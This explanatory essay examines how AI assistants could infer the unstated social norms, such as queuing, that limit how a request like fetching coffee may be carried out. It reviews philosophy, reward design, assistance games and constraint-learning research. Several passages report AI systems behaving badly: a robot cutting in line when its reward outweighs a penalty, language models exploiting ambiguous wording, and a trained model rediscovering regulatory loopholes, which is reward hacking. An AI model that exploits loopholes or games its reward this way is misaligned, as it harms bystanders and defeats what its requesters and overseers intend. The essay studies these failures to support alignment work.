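# How AI assistants infer the unstated social norms that limit how a request may be fulfilled

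## The coffee request and what it leaves unsaid

An AI assistant is a computer program, sometimes with a robot's body, that acts on requests people make in ordinary language. Requesters, the people it acts for, tend to name the result they want and leave out nearly all the limits on how the assistant may achieve it. These unstated limits matter more as assistants do more by themselves, because an assistant that shops, books and sends messages has many more chances to impose on other people than one that only answers questions. Many of the limits are social norms, which are rules of conduct that members of a community mostly follow and expect or demand of one another.

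Suppose someone in an office asks a delivery robot for a coffee from the café downstairs. The literal goal is coffee on the desk. The robot could queue and pay, push in at the front and pay, or take a cup that the barista has just set down for another customer. All three routes deliver coffee, and queuing is the slowest. The requester cannot tell from the cup which route the robot took, because the difference lies in what happened on the way and to whom. Almost everyone who makes this request means the robot to queue but leaves that unsaid.

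### Why a longer request does not help much

A request that rules out pushing in and taking other people's cups still doesn't cover every situation the robot might meet. A colleague may be holding a place in the line, phone orders may have a separate counter, a barista may wave the robot forward, or a cup may have stood unclaimed for an hour. Each case needs its own clause, and terms such as "unclaimed" and "holding a place" need further clauses to define them.

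Francis Lieber made the point with a household errand in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), a treatise on how to interpret legal texts. A housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counted eight things she leaves the servant to work out. The servant should go at once, or as soon as other work allows; spend the money on the meat rather than keep it as a present; choose the sort of meat the house normally uses for soup; get the best available at a fair price; go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall; bring back the change; add nothing harmful to the meat; and fetch it for the family, not for himself. Lieber argued that stating all eight would still not have ruled out misunderstanding, because each specification would have called for new ones, such as what counts as a fair price or how far is too far to go. He recalled nursery stories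 about a pedant who is so anxious to speak with absolute clarity that he cannot ask for anything and dies of hunger.

William Hammond, who edited the 1880 edition, added a real case in a note. In 1838 a boiler exploded on a Thames steamer and killed a fireman. The coroner's jury recorded the death in a sentence that fills most of a page and specifies even the ten gallons of scalding water and the half bushel of hot cinders. The court still found two defects in it. The jury had given a date for the fireman's presence on board but not for the explosion, and had written that he "instantly" died, which the judges thought could mean the next day.

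Lieber's eight terms also all serve the household's interests, though he does not remark on this. Paying for the meat protects the butcher too, but nothing on the list forbids the servant to elbow aside the butcher's other customers, and Lieber surely did not think the housekeeper's order allowed it. So even a patient attempt to write out what "everybody knows" missed the kind of limit that protects people who are not party to the request, such as the one against pushing ahead of others to get coffee.

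Eskridge (1995), in *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, argues that such orders usually work because the housekeeper and servant start from the same assumptions, and events bear these out as the servant carries out the task. The order can fail if either condition is missing. A servant new to the country might not share the assumptions, and one who did share them would still not know what to do if the butcher's shop were on fire. We can't take for granted that an AI assistant shares the assumptions of the person making the request.

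An unstated limit can bind the person who carries out a request even if the requester never thought of it. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives an example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone says "Show the children a game", the person asked teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first speaker objects that this was not the sort of game they meant. The objection is fair even though the speaker may never have thought of dice in connection with children. In such a case, an assistant that could read all the requester's thoughts at the moment of asking would not find the limit among them. It is less clear why the objection is fair. The reason may be that the speaker would have excluded dice if asked, or that people in general do not teach children to gamble, whatever this speaker thinks, and the example is consistent with both.

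A few pages later, Wittgenstein argues that an instruction can have gaps without being defective. We can always imagine a doubt about how to apply a rule, then a second rule to remove that doubt, and so on, but we can imagine a doubt without having it. For example, we can imagine a man who checks for an abyss behind his front door each time he opens it, without feeling any need to check ourselves. An explanation only needs to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every conceivable one. By that standard, the coffee request is adequate between two office workers, but whether it is adequate between an office worker and a machine depends on which misunderstandings the machine is prone to.

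### Norms, and things that resemble norms

The limits on the coffee errand differ in kind, and an assistant that treats them all alike will make mistakes. The most useful definition for sorting them comes from *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), a study of what a robot would need to have norms. The paper defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, something in a particular context. The instruction is a norm in a community only if enough members follow it and enough members demand that one another follow it.

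The second condition separates norms from widespread preferences, and the paper's own example involves coffee. Many people take milk in their coffee, but they do not demand this of each other, so taking milk is a popular preference. Getting in line to order is a norm because people do expect it of each other. An assistant can let the requester alone decide about milk, but the demand to wait comes from the other people in the queue, so the requester cannot excuse the robot from waiting by saying "oh, just push in."

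Collective habits fail the same test. If the regulars at the café all arrive at half past ten, a customer who comes at eleven breaks the pattern, but nobody complains. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this kind of contrast against the theory that law amounts to habits backed by threats. In Segatti's account of the objection, the theory provides no way to distinguish behaviour that merely converges and repeats from behaviour that complies with a social rule. Some regularities are not even habits in an interesting sense. Malle and colleagues give the example of walking upright, which people do because it suits their anatomy.

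People often criticise, avoid or punish those who break a norm. Any such reaction, even a frown, is called a sanction. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm because a community might uphold a norm so well that nobody ever had to punish anyone. This is sensible, but it means that an assistant can't conclude that pushing into a queue is fine just because nobody objects.

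Two other parts of the definition, context and demand, also matter for the errand. Each instruction belongs to a context, and these contexts are narrow. When Malle and colleagues asked people in early research to name the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms named applied to only one scene. Agreement ranged from 94 per cent for the most common norm to 21 per cent for the eighth. Demand varies in strength, and English speakers distinguish what is "frowned upon" from what is "forbidden" and largely agree on how to rank such terms.

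Laws and social norms only partly overlap. Under section 1 of the *Theft Act 1968*, which applies in England and Wales, a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating another's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it, whether or not the thief acts for his own benefit. A human errand-runner who knowingly takes a stranger's coffee for the boss therefore commits theft, and also breaks a norm that nearly every café customer would insist on. Pushing into a queue usually breaks only a norm. Fagundes, in *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017), writes that unwritten rules and exceptions keep queues stable without help from the state, even among strangers who will probably never meet again. He attributes this to people's readiness to repay fair treatment in kind and to punish cheats, often more harshly than the offence seems to deserve.

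Legislators do sometimes write queueing into law. The Revised Code of Washington's *Ferry queues* (2007) section makes it a traffic infraction to drive ahead of another vehicle waiting for a state ferry, unless a ferry employee has authorised it, and requires the offender to go to the back of the line. The section exempts the Keller Ferry, so a driver who jumps the line there does not break this law, though the drivers behind would probably still object. In the same state, Pierce County Code's *Ferry Queues* rule sets a $48 penalty for jumping the line at the county's own ferries.

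The remaining limits concern physical safety. For example, the robot should not carry an open cup of near-boiling coffee at speed through a crowded corridor. People demand such care of one another, so this is also a social norm, but the limit would exist without the norm because the coffee would still burn skin. An engineer can work out a safe speed from the temperature of the liquid and the robot's braking distance. A queue, by contrast, matters only because customers expect one another to respect it, so nobody can work out where the back of the line is, or that it matters, from measurements of the café that leave out those expectations.

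### Rewards and constraints

To build an assistant that respects any of this, engineers need to write the errand down in a form a program can work with. The standard form is the Markov decision process, named after the mathematician Andrey Markov. It has four ingredients. A state is a snapshot of the situation: where the robot is, who is waiting, which cup is whose. An action is a move open to the robot in that state, such as waiting, stepping forward, paying or lifting a cup. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every state that might come next. And a reward, which is just a number, scores what happens at each step. The program looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total of

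r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For an errand of a few minutes γ can simply be 1.

In this model, what comes next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how that state came about. But whether the robot may stand at the front depends on who arrived first, and whether it may lift a cup depends on who paid. If the designer's states record only positions, a robot that waited its turn and one that barged in are in the same state, and planning can't distinguish them. The designer has to include order of arrival and ownership in the state before a norm about either can have any effect.

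In a made-up scoring scheme, delivering coffee earns 20 points, each minute spent loses 1 and paying loses 3. Queuing takes eight minutes, while pushing in or taking a cup without paying takes one. On reward alone, taking a cup scores highest, as the first column of figures shows. A designer might then add a penalty of 10 for pushing in and 15 for taking a cup. Queuing now scores highest, but if a busy morning doubles the wait, pushing in does.

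| Route | Reward only, 8-minute queue | With penalties, 8-minute queue | With penalties, 16-minute queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and pay | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Push in and pay | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Take another customer's cup | 19 | 4 | 4 |

On the busy morning, the robot cuts in line, though it hasn't malfunctioned. The penalty for cutting in is part of its reward, so a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs it.

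A constraint instead rules out certain actions, whatever they would score, and the program chooses the best of the rest. If pushing in and taking cups are both ruled out, the robot queues for sixteen minutes and scores 1. If the wait grows to twenty minutes, queuing scores minus 3, which is worse than the zero for doing nothing, so the robot goes back upstairs without coffee and explains why. Most requesters would accept that, though some would be annoyed.

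Penalties and constraints differ less than they seem to. A penalty of 20 on each short cut would have worked as a constraint here, since neither short cut could then beat doing nothing. But 20 is enough only because of the other numbers. If the value of the coffee rose to 50, the robot would again take cups on a day with a half-hour queue. A designer who relies on penalties has to know in advance the most that a breach could ever gain. The problem with constraints is that norms differ in strength and sometimes conflict, and a robot can't act if every available action is forbidden. Malle and colleagues therefore favour a graded scale, from 0 for prohibited through 0.5 for optional to 1 for prescribed. They cite an algorithm for Markov decision processes that keeps as many norms as it can and treats a breach as worse the stronger the norm and the longer the breach lasts.

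The person who asked for coffee specified no penalties or forbidden actions, so the assistant must get them from somewhere else, and there are four main views about where. One is that the limits are part of what the requester wants, so an assistant that fully understood those wants would need no separate rules. Another is that the limits are a community's shared rules, visible in what its members do and choose not to do. A third, more legal view is that law, institutions and the assistant's role fill in the terms that nobody wrote. Many machine-learning researchers take the more practical view that an assistant can learn the limits from a large enough record of people's judgments about what is acceptable.

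## The view that the limits are part of what the requester wants

People who ask for coffee also want to avoid trouble with the café, and most of them would rather not have a stranger go without a drink because of them. On this view, those wants already rule out theft and queue-jumping. The view can also account for Wittgenstein's dice game, as long as a person's wants can include what they would choose if the choice came up.

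### Fetching the coffee and leaving the rest alone

The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his 2019 slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he asks what "fetch some coffee" means to a robot that starts out unsure about nearly everything its requester cares about. He treats the instruction as evidence that coffee is worth more to the requester than the robot would otherwise have guessed, other things being equal. The robot learns nothing from it about the value of the barista's goodwill or of another customer's cup, but it doesn't need to know as long as it leaves those things as they are.

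Russell argues that leaving things alone is usually a good choice, because people have long acted on their preferences and the world has roughly settled into the pattern their actions produce. Most random changes to a well-kept kitchen, for example, make it worse. In the café, a cup on the counter is meant for whoever paid for it, and a robot that takes it disrupts an arrangement that suited someone.

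Every way of getting coffee changes something. Even a robot that queues uses up milk, spends money and delays anyone who joins the line behind it. It can count pushing in as interference, and queuing as leaving things alone, only if it already treats the order of service as important and a minute's delay to later customers as unimportant.

Russell's analysis uses a formal model called an assistance game. In the simplest version, described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the players are a human and a robot. Both players' scores depend on how well the human's preferences are met, but only the human knows those preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the human might have and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. An employer faces a similar problem with an employee, except that the employee, unlike the robot, has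 interests of his own.

In such a game, the human can also use her actions to teach the robot what she values, as in an example from Russell's slides. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51, which the robot doesn't know. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would infer from this that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total value of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but the robot can infer that she has no strong preference. It then makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

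A coffee robot unsure about queue-jumping could also send a message upstairs to ask. Quanta Magazine describes a game in which Robbie the robot considers booking an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking first is worth 18, because Harriet accepts only in the 60 per cent of cases where she gains, and her average gain in those cases is 30. Russell and his collaborators proved that a robot in this position prefers to let the human decide unless it is certain what she would do.

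For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly dealt with about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn near-optimal ways of working together through repeated interaction. Both papers model only one human and one assistant, so they leave out third parties such as the other customers in a café.

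### What an unbroken vase is evidence of

If people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, an assistant can infer some of their wishes from the current state of those surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed an algorithm based on this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase is intact even though Alice has been moving around the room for some time, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

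The algorithm describes each state of the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features,

r(s) = θ · f(s)

where f(s) is the list of features in state s and θ is the list of weights, which the robot has to work out. The robot assumes that Alice acted for T steps before it arrived and that she mostly, though not always, chose the actions that served her best. For any candidate weights, it can then calculate how probable each possible history is, and add up the histories that end in the room as it now stands:

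p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

The robot looks for the reward weights that make the room's current state most probable. It adds the resulting reward to the reward for the stated errand and uses the total to plan.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one crossing in five. Its chance of surviving twenty crossings would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. With a careful person, it would almost certainly survive, so an intact vase favours the careful explanation by nearly 90 to 1.

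Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against three simpler robots. One followed only the stated reward, one was also penalized for any change to the room's features, and one was penalized for changes that made other states harder to reach.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in the path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
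| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train in batteries, as told | Succeeds | Only with a weak penalty | Only with a weak penalty | Succeeds |
| Keep the train in batteries, untold | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

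The second robot's failure with the toy train shows the danger of taking "leave everything unchanged" too literally. The train's position kept changing, so the robot immediately stopped the train by stepping on it and breaking it. The inferring robot gave the train's position no weight, because it did not help explain Alice's behavior.

The inferring robot failed on the last test because the vase stood where Alice had no reason to go. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival wasn't evidence of what she wanted, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers let the robot consider that Alice might have started anywhere in the room, she passed the vase in some of the possible histories, and the robot avoided it. Still, the method can't detect a wish that nobody's actions have tested. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want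 in the air but did nothing to put there.

The robot in these tests also had an exact model of how its world worked, and its designers had chosen the features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the hand-picked features with learned ones and simulated backwards in time from the present state. The researchers still thought such evidence could not completely replace other ways of telling a robot what to do.

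The method suits Alice's house, where an intact vase is evidence about her, better than a café. An orderly line at the counter is evidence about the customers, and the requester upstairs may have had no part in it. Shah and colleagues suggest that later work might treat an environment as the product of several people who have different tasks but share conditions such as not breaking vases. Those shared conditions look more like a community's norms than one requester's wishes.

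### What speakers leave out

The view also has a linguistic version, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice held that conversation is usually cooperative to some degree, and that speakers are expected to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. A requester who assumes that the hearer knows about queues therefore has good reason not to mention them. Saying "get me a coffee, and don't steal it" would suggest that the speaker had doubts about the hearer. So the limit is part of what the requester means, and a hearer who ignores it either misunderstands the request or pretends to.

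People often pretend in this way, and psychologists call it exploiting a loophole. *Loopholes* (2025), by Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and co-authors, opens with an example from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as a barrier, then stayed still while the marchers ducked under the horses.

For *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) surveyed 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60 per cent of the children exploited loopholes or had done so in the past. One child, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to another couch. The behaviour typically began at five or six and peaked at seven or eight. In a second study, 55 adults read stories about children's responses to their parents' requests. They expected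 a loophole to get a child into less trouble than open disobedience, and to be funnier.

The three studies in *Loopholes* also found that people reliably tell loopholes apart from both compliance and refusal. People expect others to use loopholes mostly when the two sides want different things and refusing would have negative consequences. This supports Grice's picture, since a person has to understand what a request means to deliberately exploit the gap between its words and its meaning. It also shows that people can understand a limit without respecting it.

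A later experiment raises doubts about whether the speaker's meaning is all that matters. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) asked 360 adults to rate behaviour in either morally neutral or morally serious stories. In one serious story, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch, a friend says "Put that package back", and Finn puts it back and takes a different one. In the neutral stories, participants expected a loophole to bring roughly 1.1 points less trouble than refusal on a 0-to-10 scale. In the serious ones, the gap was 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero.

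The obvious explanation is that the neighbour loses a package either way, however cleverly Finn interprets the friend's words. A defender of the requester-based view can point out that participants rated how much trouble Finn would be in with the friend, so the result could also mean that the friend simply wants no thefts. But the friend's reason for wanting that still concerns the neighbour.

Language models, the programs behind most current AI assistants, make both kinds of mistake. They sometimes fail to work out what the requester wants. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. In one task, a user asks to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can share a podcast, one earbud each. The assistant also has to mix the left and right channels and centre the balance, or each listener will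 miss part of the sound. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the tasks. The score doesn't apply to everyday requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. When models met only some of the requirements, it was often because they hadn't first checked things like the calendar or the existing settings.

Models can also understand a request and still exploit its wording. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. When asked directly, 11 of the 14 models always answered that the user wanted more than one. Yet one of the 11, Llama-3.1-70B, handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. The number of objects it had made no difference, even at 10,000.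 In one explanation, it wrote that "some" was ambiguous and chose the smallest quantity that could count as complying. The researchers had given the models the conflicting goal, so a model that exploited the wording here might still respect unstated limits without such a goal.

Training can also give a model a conflicting goal. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated institutions, 32 of them based on the original versions of real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers and others later closed. They trained a model to score well under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes, and it rediscovered 61 per cent of the historical ones. The researchers added a rule against each loophole it found, but with further training it found subtler ones. A servant paid by results would likewise have had a reason to look for gaps in the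 instructions of Lieber's housekeeper.

However, some agents that appear to seek loopholes are honestly interpreting a bad rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found 17 places where the airline and retail policies used in a test of AI agents were ambiguous or silent. In such places, an agent can lose marks for a defensible choice.

### The requester who doesn't mind

So far the requester has been someone who would object to queue-jumping. Suppose that pushing in saves four minutes and the requester values each minute at 0.2, for a gain of 0.8. The requester objects with probability p, and an objection costs c. An assistant that cares only about the requester's wishes pushes in whenever

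0.8 > p × c

If c is 4 and the requester is as likely as not to object, the expected cost is 2 and the assistant queues. If only one requester in ten would object, the expected cost is 0.4 and it pushes in. For a requester who doesn't mind at all, p is zero, and the assistant pushes in every time, however long the queue, because the formula leaves out the people waiting in it. Asking first wouldn't change this, because the requester would say "go ahead", and neither would knowing the requester better, because the assistant has already understood them perfectly.

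Russell's first principle for beneficial machines is that they should aim to realise human preferences, and he doesn't limit this to the preferences of the person giving the orders. By this principle, an assistant should consider the harm its actions could do to everyone affected.

This helps less than one might expect. Suppose four customers are ahead of the robot and each order takes a minute. If the robot goes to the front, it saves the requester four minutes and delays each of the four customers by one. The total waiting time is the same, so if everyone's minutes are worth 0.2, the gain and the loss are both 0.8 and the robot has no reason to prefer queuing. If the requester is busier than the others and values a minute at 0.3, the gain rises to 1.2 and the robot pushes in.

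The sum usually favours queuing because people hate queue-jumpers. If this adds 0.5 to each of the four customers' loss, on top of the lost minute, the total is 2.8 and the robot queues. But they mind because their community has a norm about queues. At a bar where people crowd around the counter and the staff choose whom to serve, the same delay might offend nobody. So the sum gives the right answer only because it includes preferences about the norm, and the assistant can't predict those preferences without learning the norm. This is a serious problem for the claim that an assistant needs to understand only wants. A defender could say that the norm is just one more fact about what people want, and perhaps that is right, but it's no longer a fact about the requester.

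An assistant that considers everybody must also decide how much weight to give each person. Russell cites the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that if people share the same expectations about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without harming another maximises some weighted sum of their preferences. The theorem doesn't specify the weights. With equal weights, the sum can favour what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, someone who gets so much satisfaction from everything that their gains outweigh everyone else's losses. For example, a requester who was impatient enough would always go first. Russell also describes what he calls the Somalia problem, in which a robot that gives everyone's needs equal weight leaves its owner without coffee to help people in greater need far away.

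Some preferences also seem not to deserve a place in the sum. Russell proposes giving no weight to preferences for other people's suffering or to those that stem from pride or envy. In *Quanta Magazine* he says his gut feeling is that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. Resentment of a queue-jumper, like envy, is a feeling about what somebody else has got, so a designer who excludes envy has to explain why resentment still counts. The natural explanation is that the queue-jumper broke a fair rule, but then the limit is justified by the rule and not by the resentment. Some critics go further and argue that an assistant's limits should come from its role, not from a sum of preferences.

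### The same coffee by another route

Even an assistant that weighed everyone's preferences properly might miss queue-jumping if it judged only by results, because jumping a queue, unlike breaking a vase, leaves hardly any trace. An hour after the errand, the coffee is on the desk, every customer has been served and the café looks the same whether the robot queued or pushed in.

The omission affects what a robot can learn as well as what it does. In Shah and colleagues' model, the reward depends only on the features of a state, not on the actions that led to it. Suppose their robot arrives at a café after closing time and tries to infer what people cared about during the day. The chairs are on the tables and the till is full. The day could have ended this way whether customers queued or shoved, so the robot can't tell from the scene which they did. Similarly, the robot in the far-away vase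 test couldn't tell from what it saw whether people cared about the vase.

Defenders of the view have two technical answers. One is to let the reward depend on actions. Russell writes the reward in an assistance game as R(s, a, s′; θ), a function of the state before the action, the action itself, the state after it and the human's hidden preferences θ. The reward in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also depends on the state and on the actions of both human and robot. A reward of this kind can penalize stepping in front of someone even if doing so has no lasting effect.

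The other answer is to include history in the state, such as the order of arrival or the number of people the robot has overtaken. If states record enough of the past, any preference about how things happen can be expressed as a preference about states. So the objection doesn't show that a model based on wants can't represent a norm about queuing.

But the designer still has to decide which parts of the past to record. Customers differ in both arrival time and coat colour, and the mathematics gives no reason to record one rather than the other, though only arrival time matters to the others in the queue. Even with an entry for overtaking, the robot still doesn't know whether overtaking is bad. It can't learn this from the café after closing time, because by then it can't see whether anyone overtook. It would have to see people stay in line when they could have walked to the front.

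## The view that the limits are shared rules, learned by watching people

A robot that spends a morning in the café sees customers pass up easy gains. People who are late for work stand in line for eight minutes, though the counter is a few steps away and nothing physically stops them from walking up to it. Finished coffees sit within reach, and people leave them for whoever ordered them. When many people pass up the same gain, the most likely explanation is a rule against taking it.

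Researchers call this reasoning constraint inference. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes the constraints as forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that a skilled demonstrator could have chosen but didn't. On this view, the limits on the coffee errand come from the community around the café. The robot learns the rule by watching the line, so it learns the same rule whoever sent it, even someone who doesn't mind queue-jumping.

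### From a passed-up gain to a rule

Scobee and Sastry (2019) formalized this reasoning in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning normally infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Scobee and Sastry instead take the reward as known and infer the constraints from behaviour. They start from a nominal model, a Markov decision process that describes the task without the unknown constraints. Its reward can come from a simplified goal, such as reaching the destination quickly, or from a record of how people behaved before the constraint existed.

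People don't always choose the best option available to them. The method therefore gives every possible course of action, called a trajectory, a probability that grows with its reward:

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Here R(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories the model allows. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

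A constraint C deletes some trajectories. Z then shrinks to a smaller sum, Z(C), and everything that remains becomes more probable. If an observer has watched N people act independently, the probability of all their trajectories together is

P(demonstrations | C) = the product of exp(R) over the demonstrations / Z(C)ᴺ

as long as C deletes none of them, and zero if it does. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the observer can raise this number only by making Z(C) smaller. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding anything a person actually did.

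Taken literally, this favours a ban on everything nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that result by considering only constraints that forbid a single state, action or feature, and by adding them one at a time. In each round, the algorithm picks the constraint that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when another constraint would hardly bring the predicted behaviour closer to the observed behaviour. This kind of search, which programmers call greedy, can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two rounds remove at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair of constraints would remove. The guaranteed share falls with more rounds, but never below about 63 per cent.

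Suppose queuing in the café has a total reward of −5, pushing in −2, and taking another customer's cup −1. The observer sees one customer queuing.

| Route | Reward | Probability if nothing is forbidden | Probability if theft is forbidden | Probability if both short cuts are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and pay | −5 | 0.013 | 0.047 | 1 |
| Push in and pay | −2 | 0.265 | 0.953 | 0 |
| Take another customer's cup | −1 | 0.721 | 0 | 0 |

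If nothing were forbidden, only about one customer in 76 would queue. A ban on theft removes 72 per cent of the probability and a ban on pushing in removes 27 per cent, so the algorithm infers the ban on theft first. Pushing in then accounts for 95 per cent of the remaining probability, so the algorithm infers a ban on that too, which leaves only queuing. The order depends on how tempting each short cut is, so it would be the same even if the community regarded pushing in as far worse than theft.

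The algorithm returns a list of constraints, and an observer may also want to know how confident to be in them. Suppose the observer starts with a 1 per cent belief that both short cuts are forbidden and a 99 per cent belief that nothing is. A customer certain to obey the rules would queue, while one under no rules would do so with probability 0.0132. By Bayes' rule, one queuing customer raises the belief in the rules to

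0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0132) ≈ 0.43

and a second raises it to 98 per cent. The evidence is this strong because each customer gives up so much by queuing. It also helps that the observer is considering only two possibilities, and real observers have to consider many more.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated grid of 81 squares, with 100 demonstrations of an agent travelling along the bottom edge. The algorithm found constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway, so the algorithm didn't need a ban to explain why the move was missing from the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues' robot walked through the far-away vase for a similar reason. In both cases, nobody had a reason to do the forbidden thing, so the fact that it wasn't done could not reveal the rule.

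The researchers also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room, first to learn what the walkers wanted and then to detect an obstacle placed in their way. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some blocked squares and marked three clear squares as blocked.

### A queue-jumper, a patient customer and a slow car

Now suppose the observer watches 100 customers, of whom 99 queue and one pushes in. The algorithm gives any forbidden trajectory a probability of zero, so it can't forbid pushing in once a customer has done it. It forbids only theft, and then predicts that 95 per cent of customers will push in. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that somebody may first have to remove the demonstrations that don't. Social norms rarely meet this condition. Under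 the definition used for the coffee errand, a norm only needs enough people to follow it, and in most cafés someone occasionally pushes in.

The method also depends on knowing what people want. If customers enjoyed chatting in the line so much that queuing had a reward of 0, two-thirds of them would queue even without a rule. Seeing one customer queue would then raise the observer's belief in the rules from 1 per cent to only 1.5 per cent. Conversely, an observer who assumes that everybody likes sugar, and sees people walk past the free sachets, may mistakenly conclude that the café forbids taking them.

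Even with the right reward, the method can't distinguish a prohibition from an inability. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never exceeds 4 m/s² because of its engine. The algorithm treats both as constraints of the same type. But a driver who buys a more powerful car can accelerate harder and still has to obey the speed limit. The volunteers who walked around the obstacle were also avoiding something physically in the way, so that experiment tested the mathematics on human movement but not whether the method can find a social norm.

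Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, raise a related objection to learning norms through rewards. Unless designers add further distinctions, the reward function mixes up individual preferences with community demands. The paper also describes learning by observation alone as misleading. An observer could separate preferences from demands by watching how people react to exceptions. Nobody reacts when a customer takes some sugar, but people glare at a customer who walks to the front. This method works only if somebody breaks the rule, and Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has no way to represent a breach. It would have discarded the rule after seeing one, even though the reaction to a breach is the best evidence that the rule exists.

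### Unknown goals and imperfect obedience

Researchers have since worked on each of these weaknesses under the name inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, connect the problem to unstated limits with the example of a person who is told to drive somewhere quickly and still obeys the traffic rules. They replaced Scobee and Sastry's list of forbidden items with a neural network that estimates whether an action is allowed in a given situation, so the method can handle continuous quantities such as speed.

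Training alternates between two steps. First, a simulated agent finds the most rewarding behaviour under the constraints learned so far. The network then lowers its estimate that an action is allowed if the agent took it and the human experts didn't, while an extra term discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary. The learned constraints also worked for simulated agents with different bodies and different rewards. The method requires a known reward and treats every constraint as absolute.

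*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not need to know the reward each person is pursuing, and relies instead on the variety of people's goals. Some drivers turn left, some turn right, some hurry and some don't, but all of them keep their distance from other cars. The method describes each driver's behaviour by its average on a list of measurements. If one driver spends 1 per cent of a journey close behind another car and a second driver spends 3 per cent, and both are safe, then a mixture of the two that spends 2 per cent must be safe as well. The method allows any behaviour whose averages match a mixture of the demonstrations. A driving program trained only on left and right turns can then plan a safe route straight ahead.

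The guarantee requires the learner to be cautious. Lindner and colleagues prove that the learner has no grounds for allowing any behaviour outside this region, because some set of constraints consistent with all the demonstrations would forbid it. A driver who spends 4 per cent of the time close behind other cars might be safe, but the learner can't determine that from the demonstrations. The proof also requires every demonstration to be safe, so a reckless driver in the data would enlarge the permitted region.

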